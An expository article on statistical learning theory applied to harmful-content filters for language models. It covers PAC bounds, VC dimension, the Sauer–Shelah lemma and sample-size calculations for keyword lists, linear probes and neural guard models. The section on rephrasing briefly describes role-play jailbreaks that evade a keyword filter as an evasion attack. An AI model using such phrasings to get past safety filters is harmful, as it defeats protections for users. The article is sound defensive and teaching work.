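# How many labelled prompts a harmful-content filter needs: growth-function bounds and unseen jailbreak phrasings

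## What a guarantee from labelled prompts promises

A harmful-content filter is a classifier that labels each prompt to a language model as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block the harmful ones. Most filters learn from examples. People label a collection of prompts, a training procedure picks a filter that agrees with the labels, and the system then uses that filter on prompts nobody has labelled. Statistical learning theory relates the number of labelled examples to the errors the filter will make on these new prompts. Its standard kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, traces to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant.

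Suppose a team trains a filter on n labelled prompts. The team wants to state that the filter will err on at most a share ε of future prompts, and it wants the chance that this statement is false to be at most δ. It has to allow for that chance because the n prompts might be unrepresentative by chance, and no finite n rules that out. The team needs to know how large n must be to meet both limits.

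### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a keyword list. The team writes down candidate words, training selects some of them, and the filter blocks any prompt that contains a selected word.

A linear probe reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and flags the prompt if the sum passes a threshold. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses this saving to screen a model's outputs. Probes are also small. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares a linear probe of 5,377 parameters with Llama Guard 3, a guard model of about 8 billion. In these preliminary experiments the probe had the higher F1 score (a figure, at most 100, that falls with both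 missed harm and false alarms), 86.9 against 76.9. Some filters that read activations are not linear. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) feeds 4,096 activations from the model Llama 3.1 8B into a six-layer neural network, which can draw far more complicated boundaries than a probe on the same input.

Fine-tuning uses the labelled prompts to adjust the weights of a language model, which then serves as the filter. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for instance, trains a model to give a safety decision first and then an explanation, but only the decision matters for counting errors.

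A team can also give a language model a written policy to apply. *LPG* (2026) contrasts guard models that learn a fixed taxonomy of harms with filters that read plain-language rules at the time of use, which lets a team change the rules without retraining. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for sensitive data, the policy file is the system prompt, the user's prompt is the message, and the model returns a decision. The model's weights don't change, but somebody still chooses the policy, and if labelled prompts guide that choice, choosing the policy is a form of training.

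### Training error and true error

The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all filters that training could output, and it is fixed before anyone sees the data. For a keyword list, H contains one filter for every subset of the candidate words. For a linear probe, it contains one for every setting of the weights and threshold, and for a written policy, one for every policy the team might adopt.

A filter's training error is the share of the n labelled prompts on which its output differs from the label. Its true error is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh prompt. The team can compute the training error but cares about the true error. The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

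Zero training error does not by itself guarantee that a filter will work on new prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that high accuracy on the training set "means nothing". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the standard counterexample, a predictor that stores the sample. As a prompt filter, it would block only exact copies of the harmful prompts in its training set. It would make no mistakes on the n labelled prompts, whatever they are, but would miss every harmful prompt in new traffic that is not an exact repeat.

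Memorising is the extreme case of a more ordinary problem, which is that a search through many filters can find one that fits the labelled prompts by luck. Suppose first that a single filter, fixed before the labelling began, has a true error of 5%. The chance that it classifies 100 random prompts correctly is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a clean record over 100 prompts would be strong evidence against an error that high. Now suppose that training searches through 1,000 filters, each with a true error of 5%, and returns one with a clean record. On average, about six of the thousand will have a clean record by luck, and if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is above 99%. The chosen filter's clean record is therefore almost no evidence against a 5% error, even though each filter is as accurate as the one in the first example.

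Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the difficulty comes from using the same sample both to choose the filter and to estimate its error. A valid bound therefore has to cover every filter that training might have returned.

### The finite-class bound

If H is finite, a short argument achieves this. Call a filter bad if its true error exceeds ε.

1. Take one bad filter. It handles a random prompt correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it handles n independent prompts all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
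2. H contains at most |H| bad filters. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events overlap (this is the union bound). So the probability that any bad filter has a clean record is at most |H|·e^(−εn).
3. Require this to be at most δ and solve for n:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many prompts, the chance is at least 1 − δ that every filter in H with zero training error has a true error of at most ε. Training may then return any of these filters, using any method to find it.

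A keyword list with 20 candidate words has 2^20 subsets, each defining a filter, so there are a little over a million filters and ln|H| is about 13.9. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound comes to 338 prompts, 278 more than the 60 needed for a single filter fixed in advance. Zhao describes the logarithm of |H| as the added requirement for searching the class. This requirement is modest, since each further candidate word doubles the number of filters but adds only about 14 prompts. Greater confidence also adds few prompts, with a cut in δ from 5% to 0.1% raising the total from 338 to 416. Greater accuracy requires many more, since cutting ε from 5% to 1% while keeping δ at 5% raises the total from 338 to 1,686.

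A linear probe with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, for which this formula gives no number. In *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, Blum and Sharma (2025) instead count the distinct labelings that the class can produce on a finite sample. The VC dimension of the class limits this count, which is called the growth function.

### Four premises

The 338 prompts buy a guarantee only if four things are true:

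1. The team fixes the class before it sees the data.
2. Training prompts and future prompts are independent draws from one distribution.
3. The labels are right.
4. Some filter in the class fits them without error.

|H| is meaningful only if the team fixes the class before seeing the sample. Suppose the team notices that "untraceable" appears in many of its harmful labelled prompts and swaps it into the candidate list. The list still has 20 words, but H now depends on the sample, so a correct count must include every list the team would have written had it seen other prompts. The memorising filter is an extreme example. It is a single filter for any given sample, so a team that ignored this dependence would wrongly set ln|H| = 0 and certify it with 60 prompts.

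The argument assumes a single distribution when it raises 1 − ε to the power n. The probabilities can be multiplied because the prompts are drawn independently, and the filter's chance of error on each training prompt is also its chance of error on each later prompt because both come from the same distribution. Nobody needs to know what that distribution is. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) states explicitly that guarantees of this kind hold for any distribution, provided that training and test data are drawn independently from the same one.

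Real collections can violate this premise even without an attacker. If the 338 prompts are really 34 templates with about ten light variants of each, the team has closer to 34 independent draws. A random split hides the problem. *Safety Beyond the Interface* divides the 261,000 prompts of the WildJailbreak dataset into training, validation and test parts, so all three parts come from the same pool, while live traffic comes from a different one.

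In the derivation, an error is any disagreement with the label, so the guarantee concerns agreement with the annotators. If they consistently mark some type of harmful request as harmless, a filter with a measured error of zero will let all such requests through. If the labels are inconsistent, there may be no filter in H that fits them.

Karlin gives two other reasons why a perfect fit may not exist. The correct labeling may lie outside H, or the features may not determine the label. The second problem arises easily with keyword lists, because a question about killing a stalled computer process and one about killing a neighbour can contain exactly the same candidate words.

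The union-bound argument covers any filter with zero training error, so it doesn't need the premise of a perfect fit. The premise ensures that such a filter exists for training to find. Learning theorists call the setting realizable if this premise is assumed and agnostic if it isn't. If even the best filter makes some training errors, the team needs uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error lie within ε of each other for every filter in H at once. Zhao proves that n ≥ (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) prompts are enough. For the 20-word list that means 3,511 prompts, compared with 338 under the realizable bound. The guarantee is also weaker, since a filter with a training error of 8% may have a true error as high as 13%.

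### Rephrasing and retraining

Attackers and defenders between them break two of these premises, at different moments, and it is easy to run the two failures together.

Suppose users discover that a role-play framing containing none of the listed words gets a harmful request past the keyword filter. Such a phrasing is a jailbreak. The filter and H are unchanged, but future prompts no longer come from the distribution that supplied the training prompts. Gourdeau classes this as an evasion attack, which happens after training, unlike a poisoning attack, in which the adversary interferes with the training itself. The original guarantee still holds for the old distribution, but it does not apply to the new one, and labelling ten thousand more prompts from the old source would not change that. One has to measure how badly filters do on new phrasings.

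The team then collects the jailbreaks that got through, adds role-play phrases to the candidate list and retrains. The class now depends on data the team has already seen, so the count |H| is no longer valid for those data. This would be true even if the attackers stopped immediately and the traffic never shifted again. If the team had retrained with the old candidate list, |H| would still be valid, but the added prompts would be a biased selection, because they are in the training set only because an earlier filter missed them. A team that edits a written policy after reading the filter's mistakes is in the same position, even though it doesn't retrain anything in the usual sense.

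Once the new candidate list is final, a new random sample of current traffic restores the guarantee, at least until the attackers change their prompts again.

### Why misses and false alarms need separate samples

So far ε has bounded all mistakes together, which can hide a high miss rate. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, write the overall error as a weighted sum. For a filter, this is the share of prompts that are harmful times the miss rate, plus the share that are harmless times the false-alarm rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has a true error of 0.1%, so it meets a 5% guarantee even though its miss rate is 100%.

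The team could get the miss rate below 5% by limiting the overall error, but it would have to set ε = 0.00005, which raises the bound for the 20-word list to 337,174 prompts. Only about 337 of those would be harmful, and only the harmful ones test the miss rate. It is simpler to rerun the derivation on harmful prompts alone. A filter with a miss rate above 5% catches all of n independent harmful prompts with probability at most 0.95^n, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. So 338 harmful prompts suffice, and harmless prompts cannot replace them. A 5% limit on the false-alarm rate requires another 338 harmless prompts. If the team wants both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, it can allot half of δ to each and would then need 352 prompts of each kind.

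Tong and colleagues' distribution-free method for setting a classifier's threshold needs at least 59 held-out examples of one class to keep the error on that class below 5% with 95% confidence. They describe a lung-cancer dataset of 181 patients that was too small for this guarantee because only 31 had the rarer cancer, and the other 150 did not count towards the 59.

Keeping the harmful and harmless samples separate is useful even when both kinds of prompt are plentiful. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, argue that in most applications the shares of the two classes differ between the training data and actual use. Their example is a cancer research institution, which sees far more cancer than the population at large. Likewise, a team that seeks out attack prompts will have a much larger share of harmful prompts in its dataset than in its traffic.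 This difference can change the overall error, but it doesn't change the miss rate or the false-alarm rate as long as the prompts within each class still come from the same distribution.

It is easy to forget that this proviso also applies to harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe's threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. A false-alarm rate estimated on everyday requests would be of little use to a service whose customers write crime fiction.

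## Counting the labelings a family of filters can produce

The finite-class bound does not apply to a family of filters with even one adjustable real number, because |H| is then infinite. Suppose a filter computes a score between 0 and 1 for each prompt and blocks the prompt if the score is at least some cutoff a, which is chosen in training. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, but on a finite sample many of them block exactly the same prompts. If two prompts score 0.41 and 0.58 and no other prompt scores between them, then cutoffs of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.57 all give the same result. Ten prompts with different scores can be labelled in only eleven ways, because the cutoff can fall below all the scores, above them all, or in one of the nine gaps between them.

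A labeling assigns harmful or harmless to every prompt in the sample. Ten prompts have 2^10 = 1,024 possible labelings, but this infinite class produces only eleven of them. The growth function, Π(n), is the largest number of distinct labelings that a class can produce on any n inputs. For the cutoff filter, Π(n) = n + 1. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) gives this as its first example after defining the function.

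Π(n) is at most 2^n, and also at most |H|, since each filter produces one labeling. The aim is to replace |H| with Π in the finite-class bound, which helps only if Π(n) grows much more slowly than 2^n.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible labeling of that set. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. To show that a class has VC dimension d, one finds one set of d inputs that it shatters and proves that it shatters no set of d + 1. *Growth functions and VC-dimension*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, points out that the class need not shatter every set of d inputs, and typically doesn't.

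The cutoff filter shatters any single prompt, because the cutoff can fall on either side of its score. Kandasamy, Kiefel and Salzer (2023), in *PAC bound in a finite VC class, Proof of Sauer's lemma*, list the three labelings it can produce on two points: block neither, block only the higher-scoring one, or block both. It can never block only the lower-scoring one, so it shatters no pair and d = 1.

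An interval filter blocks prompts whose score lies between two numbers a and b. Interval filters shatter any two prompts with different scores, but with three they cannot block the outer two and pass the middle one, so d = 2. When n prompts with different scores are sorted by score, an interval filter blocks either nothing or an unbroken run of neighbours. There are n(n + 1)/2 such runs, so Π(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extends the example to filters that block up to s separate bands of scores, for which d = 2s. With no limit on the number of bands, a filter could draw a tiny band around each harmful prompt in any sample, so the VC dimension is infinite and the filter is equivalent to the one that memorises its training set.

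A linear classifier on k features blocks a prompt if the weighted sum of its features is at least a threshold b. A linear probe is a linear classifier whose features are a model's activations. The class of all linear classifiers on k features has VC dimension k + 1.

First, the family shatters a set of k + 1 inputs. One has all its features equal to 0, and each of the other k has a single feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. For any labeling of these inputs, we give a feature the weight +1 if the input that carries it should be blocked and −1 if it should pass. We set b to −1/2 if the all-zero input should be blocked and to +1/2 if it should pass. The all-zero input then has a total of 0 and every other input has a total of +1 or −1, so each falls on the correct side of b.

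Second, linear classifiers cannot shatter any set of k + 2 inputs. For any such set, there are coefficients, not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of the inputs zero in every feature, because these conditions are only k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns. If the inputs with positive coefficients form one group and those with negative coefficients form another, some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. No linear classifier can block all of the first group and pass all of the second, because that shared average would then have a total both at least b and below b.

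With k = 1 this gives d = 2, one more than for the cutoff filter, because a linear classifier can also use a negative weight and block low scores. Fixing the offset at zero lowers the VC dimension from k + 1 to k (Schapire and Noarov, 2019, *Theoretical Machine Learning*).

| Class | d | Π(3) | Π(10) | Π(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on one score | 1 | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Interval on one score | 2 | 7 | 56 | 5,051 |
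| Linear classifier, two features | 3 | 8 | 92 | 9,902 |
| Every conceivable labeling | infinite | 8 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

In the first three rows, d equals the number of parameters that training can adjust. Schapire and Noarov observe that this is common but not always true, and that some classes with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. For example, a filter could give each prompt a whole-number score j and block the prompt if the j-th binary digit of a parameter a is 1. For any finite sample of prompts with distinct scores, the digits of a can be chosen to match any labelling, so the VC dimension is infinite.

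Counting labelings can also help when H is finite. Blumer and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose k features are each 0 or 1, such as the absence or presence of k candidate words. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) different such filters. For 100 words, ln|H| is therefore at least 3,431, and it grows roughly with the square of k. The VC dimension is at most 101 and grows only in proportion to k.

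### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Exact counts like those in the table are hard to get for most classes. The Sauer–Shelah lemma replaces them with a limit that depends only on d. If a class has VC dimension d, then

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For d = 3 and n = 10 the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, so the class can produce at most 176 of the 1,024 labelings. This is a lot to get from a weak assumption. All that d = 3 rules out is shattering four prompts, which means that every set of four lacks at least one of its 16 labelings. At n = 100 the same assumption leaves at most 166,751 labelings out of about 10^30.

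No smaller limit holds for every class of VC dimension d, because some classes reach this one. Blocklists of at most d exact prompts are an example. On n different prompts, such a list can block any selection of up to d prompts but no larger selection, so the number of labelings equals the sum exactly. At n = 10, the interval filter also reaches its limit of 56, but the linear classifier on two features produces only 92 labelings, while the lemma's limit is 176.

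The usual proof removes one prompt and compares the labelings before and after. Schapire and Noarov illustrate it with a class that produces six labelings of five inputs. With 1 for harmful, they are 01100, 01101, 01110, 10010, 10011 and 11001. Deleting the last digit leaves four different labelings of the first four inputs, which are 0110, 0111, 1001 and 1100. Two of these, 0110 and 1001, each came from a pair that differed only in the last digit, so the original six equals these four plus one extra for each pair.

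The general argument is an induction on n + d. Write Φ(n,d) for the sum in the lemma.

1. If n = 0 there is one labeling, the empty one, and Φ(0,d) = 1. If d = 0 the class cannot shatter even a single prompt, so all its filters agree on every prompt. They produce one labeling, and Φ(n,0) = 1.
2. Now let n and d both be at least 1, and assume the lemma for all smaller values of n + d. Let A be the set of labelings that the class produces on the first n − 1 prompts. Let B contain those members of A that the class can complete both ways, with the last prompt harmful or harmless. Each member of A accounts for one labeling of the full sample, and each member of B accounts for one more. The total is |A| + |B|.
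3. Any set that A shatters, the original class shatters too. So A has VC dimension at most d, and |A| ≤ Φ(n−1,d).
4. If B shatters a set T, the original class shatters T together with the last prompt, because it can complete every labeling in B both ways. That larger set has at most d members, so T has at most d − 1, and |B| ≤ Φ(n−1,d−1).
5. Pascal's identity is C(n−1,i) + C(n−1,i−1) = C(n,i): a choice of i items from n either leaves out the last item or includes it. Adding the two limits term by term therefore gives Φ(n−1,d) + Φ(n−1,d−1) = Φ(n,d), which completes the proof.

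Step 4 is the key step, and the small example illustrates it. There B consists of 0110 and 1001, which together shatter the first input, and the six full labelings do shatter the first and fifth inputs together. For d = 3 and n = 10, the sum in step 5 is 130 + 46 = 176.

For n ≥ d ≥ 1 a simpler expression is often enough:

Π(n) ≤ (en/d)^d

The simplified bound follows from multiplying each term C(n,i) of the sum by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1 because i ≤ d ≤ n, and then extending the sum to i = n, which only adds terms. By the binomial theorem, the result is (n/d)^d·(1 + d/n)^n, and the last factor is at most e^d. For d = 3 and n = 10, the simplified bound is about 744, more than four times the full sum of 176. Blumer and colleagues prove an intermediate bound, 2n^d/d!, which gives 333. The difference is smaller for sample sizes because they depend on the logarithm of the count, and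 ln 744 is 6.6 while ln 176 is 5.2.

For fixed d, the upper bound grows polynomially, like n^d. If d is infinite, Π(n) = 2^n for every n. No class has a growth function between polynomial and 2^n, such as one that equals 2^(n/2) for all large n.

### The double-sample argument

Π(n) cannot simply replace |H| in the finite-class bound, because the union bound adds up the probabilities of events on a list fixed in advance, whereas the list of labelings depends on which prompts are in the sample. A worse problem is that a labeling of n prompts does not determine what a filter does on other prompts. All the filters with no training errors produce the same, correct labeling of the sample, yet their true errors may be very different.

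Vapnik and Chervonenkis get around this by comparing the training sample with a second sample of n prompts, drawn independently from the same distribution. The second sample exists only in the proof, so nobody has to collect or label it. It helps because a filter's mistakes on the second sample, unlike the filter's true error, depend only on how it labels finitely many prompts.

The guarantee fails if some filter in H makes no mistakes on the first sample but has a true error above ε. Such a filter makes more than εn mistakes on average on the second sample. Blumer and colleagues show that for n ≥ 2/ε it makes at least εn/2 mistakes there with probability above one half. So the probability of failure is at most twice the probability that some filter makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second.

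To bound the probability of a lopsided result, pair the first prompt of one sample with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Toss a fair coin for each pair and swap its two prompts between the samples if the coin lands heads. All 2n prompts are independent draws from one distribution, so the swapping changes no probabilities. Now hold the 2n prompts fixed and consider a single labeling of them that contains at least εn/2 mistakes. A lopsided result requires every mistake to end up in the second sample. If both members of some pair are mistakes, this cannot happen. Otherwise each mistake depends on its own coin, and the chance that they all land in the second sample is at most 2^(−εn/2). Twenty mistakes would do so about once in a million trials. (Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over all possible orderings of the 2n prompts, and Blumer and colleagues do the same for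 the version given here, which leads to the same factor.)

What remains is to count. Once the 2n prompts are fixed, so is the list of labelings, and it has at most Π(2n) entries. Two filters with the same labeling make the same mistakes on both samples, so Schapire and Noarov keep one representative filter for each labeling and discard the rest. The union bound over the representatives gives at most Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2). Since this holds whatever the 2n prompts are, it also holds on average over random draws of them. Restoring the factor of two from the first step gives the bound:

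Pr[some filter with no training errors has true error above ε] ≤ 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2)

If n is below 2/ε the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality is true but useless.

The bound multiplies a count that grows with n by an exponential that shrinks with n. For the cutoff filter, Π(2n) = 2n + 1. With ε = 5%, the right-hand side is about 71 at n = 100, which is too large to constrain a probability, and about 0.0001 at n = 1,000. For any class of finite VC dimension, the count grows at most polynomially, so the exponential eventually outweighs it and some sample size is enough. For a class that shatters arbitrarily large sets, Π(2n) = 2^(2n), and the right-hand side grows as prompts are added.

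Blumer and colleagues show that no learner can give a distribution-free guarantee when d is infinite. For every n, such a class shatters some set of 2n prompts. Suppose traffic consists of these prompts in equal shares. A training sample of n prompts reveals the labels of at most half of them. Every labeling of the rest is still consistent with some filter in the class, so a learner can do no better than guess there. Averaged over all possible correct labelings, it is wrong on at least a quarter of traffic.

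As with the finite-class bound, the same limit applies to the miss rate if the sample contains only harmful prompts. Π stays the same because H has not changed.

For certain pathological infinite classes of filters, the probability that some filter in the class fails is undefined. Blumer and colleagues assume a technical condition that excludes these classes, and they remark that virtually any class one might consider in machine learning satisfies it.

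### When no filter fits perfectly

For the agnostic setting, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a uniform-convergence bound:

Pr[for some filter, training error and true error differ by more than ε] ≤ 4Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8)

The steps are the same as before, except that a lopsided result now means some filter's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. For one labeling, the coin tosses produce a difference that large with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8), by a standard inequality for sums of independent bounded terms. There are at most Π(2n) labelings, and replacing the true error with the error on the second sample multiplies the bound by another factor of two.

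Solving this bound for n gives a sample size that scales with 1/ε², apart from the slowly growing logarithm of Π(2n), while the realizable bound scales with 1/ε. They differ because in the realizable argument a single training error eliminates a filter, and a filter with a true error of 5% makes one about every twenty prompts. In the agnostic setting, a filter can make errors and still be chosen, so the team has to estimate its error rate, and that estimate is noisy. If a filter's true error is 20%, its measured error has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points on 100 prompts, 2 points on 400, and 0.4 on 10,000. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so halving ε requires four times as many prompts.

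At ε = 5%, before allowing for growth in Π, each extra prompt lowers the logarithm of the realizable bound by about 0.017 and the logarithm of the agnostic bound by about 0.0003. The first reduction is about 55 times the second.

The agnostic bound's full sample size is needed only when error rates are substantial. Blumer and colleagues derive an intermediate result from later work by Vapnik. Except with probability at most 8Π(2n)·exp(−εn/16), every filter whose training error is at most ε/2 has a true error of at most ε. The required n again scales with 1/ε, even though the filter may make some mistakes on the training prompts. Estimates of a low error rate are less noisy than estimates of a rate near 50%, and the agnostic bound has to cover both.

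### Origins of the lemma and the bounds

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (1968). According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), the lemma appears there as the first theorem, without proof, and the introduction already gives "the construction of learning algorithms" as the purpose. The 1971 paper proved the lemma with a slightly weaker limit, in which the sum runs one term further, to C(n,d+1). With d = 3 and n = 10, that allows up to 385 labelings instead of 176.

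Norbert Sauer, who had no interest in learning theory, published the sharp form in 1972. The online essay *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* reproduces Sauer's recollection that he heard the question from Paul Erdős, who was visiting Calgary, and found a proof within a few weeks. Shelah reached the same result from mathematical logic in *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories* (1972). He states in a remark that he and Micha Perles had proved it, and that Sauer proved it later and independently. Some papers therefore use the name "Sauer–Shelah–Perles", including *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over $k$-ary Alphabets* (2026), which extends the lemma to classifiers with more than two possible outputs. The VC dimension does not determine what such classifiers can learn, so the counts given here do not carry over directly to a guard model that sorts prompts into several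 categories of harm.

Blumer and colleagues connected this work to Valiant's PAC model in 1989. They proved the realizable bound in the form given above and showed that, for the well-behaved classes they consider, finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for learning. *Sauer-Shelah Lemma* (Keskin, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the lemma in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### A worst case over samples

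Π(n) is the maximum over all possible samples of n inputs, and a team's actual sample may allow far fewer labelings. Suppose the score in the cutoff filter comes from a crude detector that only outputs 0 or 1. The filter can then block everything, block only the prompts that score 1, or block nothing. That makes three labelings however many prompts there are, while the maximum is n + 1, or 101 for 100 prompts. The second half of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper replaces the maximum with the expected logarithm of the number of labelings on a sample from the actual distribution. Training and true errors converge for the whole class exactly when this expected value, divided by n, tends to zero. This condition is sharper, but the maximum can be calculated from the class alone, while the expected value depends on the distribution of prompts, which the team doesn't know.

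The lemma's bound also does not depend on which filter training returned. A linear probe on 4,096 activations belongs to a class with d = 4,097, even if training puts nearly all the weight on three of them. If the team had chosen only those three activations before seeing the data, d would be 4. Two probes from the same class, trained on the same number of prompts, get the same value of 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2), even if one separates harmful from harmless prompts by a wide margin and the other barely separates them.

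A small d does not make a filter accurate. A cutoff on prompt length has d = 1, and with enough data its training error will be close to its true error, but both may be 40%. A large d weakens the upper limit on the probability of failure, often so much that the limit exceeds 1, but this does not show that the filter is inaccurate. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* concludes that the original bounds are not usable for practical machine learning, which needs results that depend on the data and the training algorithm.

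## Calculating the number of labelled prompts for different filters

Working out a sample size for a particular filter takes four steps.

1. Name the class. List everything that anyone may choose with the labelled prompts in view, such as the words on a list, the weights and threshold of a probe, or the text of a policy. The team must settle everything else beforehand.
2. Measure the class, either by counting its members or by bounding its VC dimension d.
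3. Choose ε and δ, and decide whether ε limits the overall error, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate.
4. Solve for n.

Take ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and assume the realizable setting. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, the finite-class bound becomes

n ≥ 100 × (ln|H| + 3.0)

For a class measured by its VC dimension, Schapire and Noarov write the growth-function bound with ε on its own. Solving their version for n gives n ≥ (2/ε) × (log₂Π(2n) + log₂(1/δ) + 1). With the Sauer–Shelah limit (2en/d)^d in place of Π(2n), this becomes

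n ≥ 200 × (d·log₂(2en/d) + 5.3)

Both bounds are valid, so the team may use whichever gives the smaller number. To limit misses and false alarms separately, the team needs n harmful and n harmless prompts. Under the finite-class bound, each sample needs 69 more prompts for both limits to hold together with 95% confidence.

### Keyword lists

Suppose training may select any subset of 1,000 candidate words. There are 2^1,000 subsets, so ln|H| = 1,000 × 0.6931 = 693.1, and n = 100 × (693.1 + 3.0), which comes to 69,615 prompts. Each candidate word adds about 69 prompts to the requirement, whether or not training selects it.

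Capping the length of the final list greatly reduces the number of labelled prompts needed. If training may select at most 20 of the 1,000 words, there are C(1000,0) + C(1000,1) + … + C(1000,20) possible lists, or about 3.5 × 10^41. The logarithm of that is 95.6, and n falls to 9,865. The team has to impose the cap before training. If training could pick any subset and happened to stop at 18 words, the class would still have 2^1,000 members and the team would still need 69,615 prompts.

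VC dimension is a poor measure of this class. Here d is exactly 1,000, because the lists shatter a set of 1,000 prompts that each contain a single, different candidate word, and no class can shatter more than log₂|H| prompts, which is 1,000 for this class. The growth-function bound then requires 2.8 million prompts, 40 times the finite-class figure. The bound is this large because its formula uses only d, so it must also hold for other classes with d = 1,000, including ones that produce far more than 2^1,000 labelings.

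### Linear probes

A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights and a threshold, so d = 4,097. The unknown n appears on both sides of the growth-function formula. The simplest way to solve it is to guess n, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Starting from 1 million, the results are 8.5 million, 11.0 million and 11.3 million, and they settle at 11.4 million labelled prompts. At that value of n, log₂(2en/d) is 13.88, and the right-hand side, 200 × (4,097 × 13.88 + 5.3), is also about 11.4 million.

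In that calculation, the weights can be any real numbers. But a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so the class of probes is finite. With 16 bits for each of 4,097 numbers, there are at most 2^65,552 different probes. Then ln|H| = 65,552 × ln 2 = 45,437, and n = 4.54 million.

The finite-class bound is cruder than the growth-function bound but requires fewer prompts for this probe. The growth-function bound counts fewer possibilities, about 13.9 bits per weight against 16, but its double-sample argument requires 200 prompts per bit, whereas the finite-class bound requires 69. Each weight therefore requires about 2,777 prompts under the growth-function bound and 1,109 under the finite-class bound. The finite-class bound remains the better method for this probe up to about 40 bits per weight. If training runs at higher precision and the team rounds the weights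 afterwards, the finite-class bound applies only if the rounded probe classifies every labelled prompt correctly.

Many deployed probes read more than one set of activations. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* scores every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system escalates the conversation as soon as a score passes the threshold. This enlarges the growth function. A sample of n texts with 1,000 tokens each contains 1,000n activation vectors, whose labels determine those of the texts, so Π(n) is at most (1,000en/d)^d. For 4,096 activations, the growth-function figure rises from 11.4 million to 20.2 million. The 16-bit figure stays at 4.54 million because the number of possible weight settings is the same however the filter uses them.

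The same paper's probe also reads every layer of the model at once. Its worked example has 46 layers of 4,096 activations, which makes 188,416 features and d = 188,417. The growth-function bound gives 523 million prompts, and the 16-bit count gives 209 million. A team could instead train a separate probe on each layer and keep the best one. Choosing among a few dozen alternatives requires far fewer extra prompts than adding adjustable weights. Here it multiplies the size of the original class by 46, and since ln 46 is 3.8, it adds only 383 prompts to the 4.54 million.

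### Neural networks and fine-tuned language models

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from ReLUs are piecewise linear. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension at most of order WL·log W.

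The proof bounds the number of ways the network can label a fixed sample of prompts as its weights vary. As long as no ReLU switches between on and off for any prompt in the sample, the network's output on each prompt is a polynomial in the weights. Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns that a collection of polynomials in W variables can produce by a quantity raised to the power W. The proof applies this theorem layer by layer, first to the ReLUs and finally to the output, and multiplies together up to L such bounds. The logarithm of the number of labelings is therefore at most roughly WL times a logarithmic factor. If the network shatters d prompts, the number of labelings is at least 2^d, which gives the bound on d.

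Bartlett and colleagues also construct networks whose VC dimension is of order WL·log(W/L), so a bound that holds for every network of a given size can't be much smaller than this. Their construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights and uses the later layers to read them out, a few digits at a time. This is similar to the one-parameter filter that looks up digits of a number, but more efficient.

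The theorem gives explicit constants, so we can apply it to a modest filter with one layer of 100 ReLUs between 4,096 activations and the output. This filter has 409,801 weights. Its VC dimension is at most 10.9 million, about 27 per weight, and the growth-function bound requires 30 billion prompts. Bartlett and colleagues also bound the growth function directly, and using that bound instead of the VC dimension reduces the number to 3.3 billion. Counting the possible networks with 16-bit weights reduces it to 454 million. This count treats two networks as different even if they differ only in the order of their hidden units, but correcting for all 100! orderings would reduce the number by only about 36,000.

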